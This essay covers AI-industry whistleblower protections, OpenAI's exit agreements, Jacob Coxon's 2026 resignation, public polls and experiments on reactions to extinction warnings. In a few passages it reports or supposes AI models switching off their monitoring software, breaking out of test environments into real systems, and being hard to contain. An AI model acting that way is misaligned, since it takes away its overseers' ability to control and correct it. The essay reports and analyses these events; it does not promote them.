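Employees also have a financial reason to be careful about what they say. Companies usually grant shares that "vest" in installments, meaning the employee comes to own them over time. Someone who loses their job one year into a four-year grant worth $4 million would typically lose $3 million in unvested shares. Reputation matters too, because there are only a few frontier companies, and one with secrets to protect may well hesitate to hire someone who has exposed a rival's.

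The law gives these employees little protection, because most American whistleblower laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and training a model that might escape control next year is legal in most places. Employees who resign before speaking, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic in September 2026, can no longer be fired, but their confidentiality agreements normally still apply.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

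In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement. According to a passage of her article that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. So before Piper's article, outsiders could not tell whether former OpenAI staff were silent because they were content or because they were protecting their equity.

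Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause embarrassing and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but the threat was still real, because employees deciding whether to sign had no reason to think the company was bluffing.

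Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticizing them. A writer in *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted that everyone had received the message and pointed out that people who were still bound couldn't disclose that they were.

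In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegal. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, then pressed the company. He later wrote the main federal bill on the subject.

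### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed it. Seven signers gave their names, including Kokotajlo, and six did not. All four who still worked at OpenAI were among the anonymous ones, which is itself some evidence for the letter's complaint. The signers asked every frontier company to commit to the following:

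- It will not ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organization.
- It will let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

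The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept because it leaves each employee to judge when the other channels have failed. An impatient employee could decide this after a week. The signers tried to limit this risk by agreeing that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first.

OpenAI answered that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that OpenAI had also formed a Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, which included many of its board members. Neither gave employees a route to someone outside the company, which was what the signers wanted most. In its safety policy that October, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause existed. That met much of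 the first commitment, but Anthropic could change the policy at any time.

### What the law protects

| Law | Status | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's transparency rules for frontier AI | State attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has power to investigate |
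| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | In force | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act | Their employer or public authorities; the public in some cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former AI employees | Substantial and specific dangers, breaches of federal law, security flaws | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |

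SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A chatbot that drove 60 users to suicide over a year would probably not qualify, because the deaths would not come from one incident.

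The law gives fairly strong protection to the people it covers. A company may not use a contract to block a protected report. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

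That shift in the burden of proof matters because an employer's motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 probably would not have helped her, because the harms she raised fell too far short of a catastrophe.

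Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed which employees the law protects. The criticism is fair, because the people who build a model may see a problem before the safety team does. But "illusion" is too strong, since the law does protect people on safety teams, and other employees keep their older right to report violations of the law.

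In Congress, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed the bill still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covered contractors. In mid-September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), a policy group, still listed whistleblower protection among the measures Congress should consider.

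Congress could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft would override state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Employees might gain protection if the federal law included Grassley's text, but they could also end up with less than they have now.

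### An engineer with a warning

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on speeding up training runs at a frontier AI company. In a few tests, the company's newest model switched off the software that monitors it. No rule forbids the company's plan to train a much larger model with the same monitoring, but the engineer thinks the larger model will escape control.

SB 53 probably doesn't protect her if she reports this danger, because handling safety incidents isn't her job. It could protect a colleague on the safety team who took the same worry to the attorney general, since the dangers the law lists include a model evading its developer's control. He would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger on the scale the law requires. The test results would help him, but a court could decide either way on whether a plan for a model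 poses such a danger before the model exists.

The engineer may instead be able to report a violation of SB 53, which requires large frontier companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If her company promised in its framework to improve monitoring before any larger training run, she could report that it broke the promise, but she would have much less to report if it promised only "appropriate" monitoring. So a company that writes a vague framework also leaves its staff with less protection, whether or not it means to.

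She would be better protected in New York, the one state that Sayidali and colleagues single out for protecting more than reports of legal violations. The federal bill would protect both her and her colleague, and it sets no minimum number of deaths, but they would have to describe a "substantial and specific" danger. The failed monitoring tests might meet that standard, but a general fear of superhuman AI would not.

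A coworker in Paris would start with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. She could argue to the EU's AI Office that training the larger model with monitoring known to fail would very likely breach that duty. If the authorities failed to act within a few months, or the danger to the public was imminent, she could go to a newspaper and keep her protection. But she would need reasonable grounds to think the duty applied to a model still in planning. In London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a 1998 law protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

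These protections don't cover the San Francisco engineer if she gives an interview. SB 53 and the federal bill cover reports to officials and managers, but neither lists journalists, outside researchers or the public as recipients.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without any safeguards. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a company whose methods leak may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Colleagues also speak more frankly about a model's faults if they don't expect their words to be made public.

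The Right to Warn signers accepted much of this when they agreed to protect trade secrets. California's legislators did too. They allowed companies to redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and they exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law.

These reasons are much stronger for some information than for other information. A thief could do almost nothing with the sentence "The model disabled its monitoring in three tests out of ten", though a rival might learn something from it about how advanced the model is. A confidentiality agreement that restricts this sentence as tightly as the model's weights protects the company from embarrassment as well as theft.

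In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly checked their phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

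At least one of the researchers, Korbak, talked to outsiders as part of the job. Korbak had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much with outside safety organizations. But OpenAI's objection to auto-deleting messages is reasonable, because a company can't investigate a leak if the messages are gone. The deleted messages could equally have cleared the researchers, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

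Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers warned the firings could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues. That seems likely even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Other employees don't know exactly what the three said to Greenblatt, so it is safer for them to say less to everyone. SB 53 would do little to reassure them, since an outside safety group is not on its list of recipients.

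Twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, their letter also gives a reason not to rely on internal channels alone: months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

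Confidential reporting to a regulator is the most promising compromise, because it protects the company's secrets while getting the warning to someone without a stake in the launch date. It works only if the regulator understands the warning and can act on it. California's attorney general can pass a report on to the governor or the federal government, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules in the state's AI law, SB 53. OpenAI took in more than that every half hour at the revenue rate it reached in late 2025. SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general power to stop a training run. The public will see only an annual summary without names or company secrets, starting in 2027, so confidential reporting does little for people who want a say in the risks they face.

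## Jacob Coxon's resignation and what followed

Jacob Coxon made his warning public in September 2026 instead of taking it confidentially to a regulator. Within a week, the post announcing his resignation from Anthropic had 169 million views, by X's count.

### The thread

Coxon wrote seven posts on the evening of September 8, Pacific time. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In the first post, he said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was acting responsibly. He said both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

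*I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes much of the rest. Coxon predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and gain real power. Reporting what he had heard at work, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press admit in private that they are afraid. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they try to build powerful AI first.

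Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake, and thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He said little about remedies, except that the solution might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objects that Coxon never told people what they should do. That is fair, since an ordinary reader can't arrange a ban, but his account can be worth hearing even without a plan.

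Coxon also gave no argument that AI would cause extinction. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, complains in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that nobody in Coxon's camp has carefully explained how a superintelligent machine that wanted to kill everyone would do it. He still valued the thread as evidence of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, which Coxon was in a position to know. That reading seems right, because someone who works on pretraining hears what colleagues fear but has no special knowledge of whether those fears will come true.

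### Agreement from serving staff

Several colleagues confirmed his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

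Coxon had written about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. A person could consistently give extinction a 10 percent chance by 2036 and a 1 percent chance by 2030, so Hubinger confirmed the fear of extinction but not Coxon's date. This difference is missing from paddo's summary, which puts Hubinger's estimate at more than 10 percent "this decade".

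The figure was not unusual for the field. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47 percent of the researchers asked about extinction or similar disempowerment put the chance at 10 percent or more, though the question set no time limit. It was far more unusual for the head of alignment science at a frontier company to give such a figure publicly and admit that there was no plan.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected further replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no estimate of the probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution",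 according to paddo.

These replies can't show how common the fear is. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, and those who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to say so, since they would have had to argue publicly with their own colleagues. Zeteo focused on why those who replied had waited to speak, asking, if they had known about the danger for so long, "what took you all so long?"

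### What the companies said

Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, publishing an essay on September 12 that called for slower development. In a passage quoted by PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The next day he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

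That remark about lying supports Coxon's complaint that executives say less in public than in private. Any such failure of candor was only partial, because Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction. But the statement contained no probability, and signing it was easier than telling an interviewer how worried they were.

In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger but still planned to keep building. Coxon was more generous, telling ABC News (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026) that the essay was "a substantial step" toward the slowdown he wanted. Both responded within about a day of the essay's publication, too early to know whether Anthropic would do anything differently.

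### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones

More senior people had said much the same before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's departure with several earlier ones:

| Who left | When | Company | Message | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Google | Left so that he could speak freely about the risks | None counted; he spoke to The New York Times |
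| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026) that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably refers to views, and X can count the same person more than once. Even so, his first post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

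One explanation, from paddo, is that the companies' own staff backed Coxon up. Colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations, so readers could dismiss them as one person's complaint. At OpenAI in 2024 there was a reason for silence, since Leike left in the same month that Vox revealed the company's exit agreements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the reaction to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people start to voice an opinion they had been hiding once they see others doing so.

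The timing fits this explanation only partly. Hubinger replied early enough to have helped the thread spread. By the time Zeteo collected the posts, his reply had 40 million views, while the Coxon post he quoted had 24 million. But Wang and another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, didn't post until the following afternoon and evening. If the thread reached 100 million views overnight, they were reacting to a thread that had already spread.

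A letter from July is also evidence against the explanation. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Far more serving staff signed the letter than replied to Coxon, yet it caused much less of a stir, so agreement from insiders can't be enough by itself to cause one. The signatories asked for policy tools in careful language, whereas Hubinger gave a probability that everyone would die.

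Coxon's wording was also blunter than his predecessors'. Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities in his line about shiny products, and the line people quoted from Sharma didn't specify the peril. Coxon told readers that their lives were at stake and named the companies responsible.

Readers had also been frightened that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. By September 2026, people had read news reports of AI escaping control, something they had to imagine in 2024. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was old and that people were finally scared enough to believe it. Coxon told ABC News that the level of engagement had surprised him and that the moment was "ripe".

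Coxon's case differed from the others in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The agreement of current staff probably did more to make the thread credible than to spread it. It is much harder to believe that a lone employee who resigns has a grudge or has misread his colleagues when the company's current head of alignment science agrees with him.

Politicians in both parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already preparing a bill to pause AI development, cited AI builders' own admissions. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

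### Objections to Coxon

Critics first attacked Coxon's experience. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, put his time at Anthropic at about six weeks, or a few months at most. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but objected to false claims about his career, some possibly copied from an inaccurate AI-written profile. Coxon had spent over two years at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, so the total of three years is about right.

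Coxon's short time at Anthropic weakens what he said about the company in particular, but readers can rely instead on Hubinger and the others who called his account accurate. ABC News introduced him as a former safety researcher, which would have given him more authority on alignment than he had, because he worked on pretraining.

Skeptics also found that he had arranged press coverage. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Coxon later told ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response". That is hard to reconcile with giving an exclusive to a national newspaper, though the scale of the response could still have surprised him. But people who want a warning to be heard normally contact a reporter first, and the arrangement with the Journal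 could not have made Hubinger agree with him.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Coxon had insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, it can surely handle some work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that might reach a trillion dollars. Investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history, and the warning makes AI sound that powerful.

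Insiders mostly answered a cruder charge than Serazio's, that they didn't mean what they said. Thomas wrote that he would burn his Anthropic shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo wondered whether he would still feel that way once the company went public. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, because he gave something up. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned two months before his shares would have vested. None of this answers Serazio's argument that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

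Serazio's own research suggests a better reply. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and empowerment, for example by showing AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction made people buy software, some company would presumably have used it in a commercial. Investors may react differently, since they could take a warning as a sign of how valuable the technology will be. But they could also take it as a sign that governments will restrict the technology, which would lower the value of the shares. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

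Marcus makes a stronger claim, that every new round of doom talk leads venture capitalists to invest billions more. He gives no evidence that separates the effect of the talk from the effect of the products, which were improving quickly over the same years. OpenAI is one good example in his favor, since Elon Musk testified that fear of AI led him to help found it. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. The industry has spread the story, but Turing, Wiener and Good were worrying in public about losing control of machines decades before there were AI companies to invest in.

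### What the polls can show

YouGov has asked Americans several times, in the same words, how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46 percent in the top two categories of concern, and that November, YouGov (2023) found 43 percent. Hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction between the two polls, but American concern, if anything, fell slightly. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see* (2023) reported a sudden rise that year in the share who named AI as a top threat to human survival. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions and countries were different, but a campaigner could cite either one to argue that the warnings had worked or failed.

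By 2026 the American answers had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares them with those from 2023:

| Group | Concerned in 2023 | Concerned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Coxon's thread was probably not the main cause of the rise in worry among liberals. The comparison covers three years, and he was famous for at most a few weeks of them. YouGov published it at about the time of his thread, so some or all of the people polled in 2026 may have answered before he resigned. The summer's break-ins had already happened by then. Liberals had also watched a Republican administration make winning the AI race a priority, which may have made them more suspicious of the technology, though this is a guess. If the thread had been the main cause, conservatives should have become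 more worried too, unless they hardly saw it or didn't believe it.

To isolate the thread's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the question in the first week of September, after the summer's incidents, and again between September 9 and 11, before Amodei's essay added a second big story. Even a clear jump would have reflected all the replies and television coverage as well as the thread, and it would not have shown whether the worry lasted.

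Other polls from that fall found widespread concern, but they can't show a change because there are no earlier results to compare them with. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That is well above YouGov's figure for either liberals or conservatives, probably in part because of the wording. It takes less worry to be concerned that AI "could threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race.

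CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published ten days after the thread, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to the ban Coxon had suggested. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of adults in October thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought progress was too slow. Many conservatives therefore seem to want slower progress for reasons other than fear of extinction.

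Answering a poll question about extinction also has no consequences for the respondent. In an earlier YouGov poll in the US, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion. People who used AI often were much more worried than people who never did (63 percent against 37 percent), which is some evidence against the idea that familiarity calms people. None of these questions measures whether people care about AI enough to change how they vote.

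### From September to December

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Outsiders depend heavily on those reports to judge whether a model is safe. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded employees to quit as Coxon and Robinson had.

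On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models internal.

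Coxon had described fears about machines that didn't exist yet, while the employees in the Axios report were afraid of models their companies had already built. The "many" employees could be dozens or thousands, and outsiders can't examine the tests. But neither company called the fears groundless. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The last point seems right, since a model that can escape from a test can do so without being released, and a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor.

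### Should worried staff stay or leave?

The simplest argument for leaving is that a frontier company can't build superhuman AI without skilled people, so someone who thinks the result may kill everyone should stop helping, just as an engineer who thought a bridge would collapse should stop building it. People who leave can also speak more freely, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, which is why Hinton left Google. Worried employees who stay may also give their company an undeserved reputation for responsibility. A minister who hears that a company employs many people devoted to safety may conclude that it has the risks under control.

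The usual argument for staying is that someone less worried would take the job. This argument works only for people who would do the job differently from their replacements, for example by refusing to approve a dangerous test. If the replacement would do nearly the same work, the employee's choice has little effect on the company's speed or safety. Anthropic reasons the same way when it races because it thinks others would be less responsible, and nobody will slow down if every company and employee reasons like this.

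Access gives employees better reasons to stay. Alignment researchers need to study the most capable models, which are inside the companies. Insiders also learn of problems months before the public does, and they can confirm what others say. Hubinger's reply carried weight because he still ran alignment science at Anthropic. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had resigned in 2024, nobody inside could have backed him up.

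Whether a researcher should quit therefore depends largely on the job. Coxon's work in pretraining made models more capable, which by his own account of the danger added to it, so he had a strong reason to quit. Hubinger works on alignment, which has to be solved before superhuman AI would be safe. Both may have chosen correctly. But alignment research also makes models more useful and easier to sell, so a safety researcher whose findings never delay a launch may contribute more to sales than to safety.

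Where people go after they resign also matters. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, which gave OpenAI a competitor and both companies a reason to hurry. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. People who move to a university or a government testing institute take their expertise from the companies competing to build AI to those who can check the companies' claims, but they usually earn much less and have less access to the newest models.

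One resignation rarely stops a project, but a company would struggle to train its next model if a few hundred key people left together. Bengio addressed safety-minded staff as a group, and a group could announce in advance what would make all its members leave, such as a decision to train a larger model after the current one had evaded its monitoring. Until then, they would keep their access, and the company would have a reason to heed their warning. The threat would work only if executives believed it, and the employees would have to be willing to lose their unvested shares just before a stock market listing.

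## Experiments on how audiences respond to warnings

Polls couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's thread from that of other events that month, but experiments can better isolate the effect of a message. Several teams have tested how people respond to talks, essays, headlines and slogans about AI, though only some used proper comparison groups.

### Belief, salience and action

Suppose a retired teacher reads an article about AI and raises her estimate of the extinction risk from 5 to 15 percent. Her belief has changed, but she may still name prices and health care when a pollster asks which issues will decide her vote. In that case, AI has not become more salient to her. Even if AI went to the top of her list, she might never write to her senator.

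Most experiments measure only belief, because that takes one question before the warning and one after. Campaigners care more about how high people rank the issue and whether they act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials decide what happens to it. The paper draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

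Poll support for a policy is also a poor guide to what people will push for. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that in June 2026, 57 percent of likely US voters chose a ban on local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38 percent chose it when the alternative was data centers with safety rules. These answers are consistent, since someone who likes regulated data centers best and a ban second would choose the ban only in the first case. But a campaigner who read the 57 percent as demand for a ban would overestimate how many people would push for one.

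### A Harvard audience hears the case

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, because its developers couldn't make sure it had the goals they wanted. Soares presented the case at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

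*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed a survey both before and after it. The survey asked them to estimate the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 respondents, 54 (61 percent) gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

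| Heard about the topic before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed most, probably because the others had already heard the arguments. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

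Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times as likely as they would be if people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down. That is strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't rule out that people changed their answers to be polite. They had just spent an hour with a persuasive author when they answered his question again, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and people who thought the talk was nonsense may have been more likely to leave early. The answers were also ranges, so someone whose estimate went from 59 to 61 percent would count as having moved 20 points.

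The audience was already far more worried than most. Its mean estimate before the talk was about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023, and 93 percent already agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The result is still useful as a rough measure of how an hour-long talk can affect willing listeners, but it is very weak evidence about people who would never attend one.

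### Short arguments and replies to them

In 2024 AI Impacts, the group behind the largest surveys of AI researchers, tested arguments that AI is an existential risk on about 570 Americans, most of whom had not sought out such arguments. According to its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, then estimated it again. A typical argument, set out in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. On this argument, the systems will be highly competent because developers will select for competence, and so they will end up controlling the future.

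In the first round, each argument had counterarguments printed under it. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it. The organizers then dropped the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent. If the arguments had no effect and answers varied at random, a gap that large between the two groups would still appear about 7 percent of the time.

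The comparison text was an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music, but it was introduced as another argument that AI threatens humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was the third worst at raising estimates. One participant scored an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Message testers often ask people how compelling they found a text, but these answers suggest that the question measures very little.

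The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is a concern for organizers of open letters, since the letters depend on it. A commenter on the post offered a good explanation. The text gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, but participants had started at an average of 24 percent, so a person who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate.

AI Impacts calls this a "small and scrappy poll" and didn't analyze it carefully. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a much higher figure: 79 percent of 100 people said that reading a text for about three minutes had made them more concerned. But Wilson asked only afterward whether the text had changed their minds, and didn't record their earlier views. Twenty of the respondents were friends and family. The texts differed from those AI Impacts used, which may explain part of the gap between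 79 percent and 20 percent, but the gap is large enough to be a reason for suspicion of all such self-reports, including those of Vael Gates's interviewees.

### Alarming articles

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which a one-sentence warning had little effect on Americans' support for developing AI. Support was 59 percent among those who read that AI could improve lives and 55 percent among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

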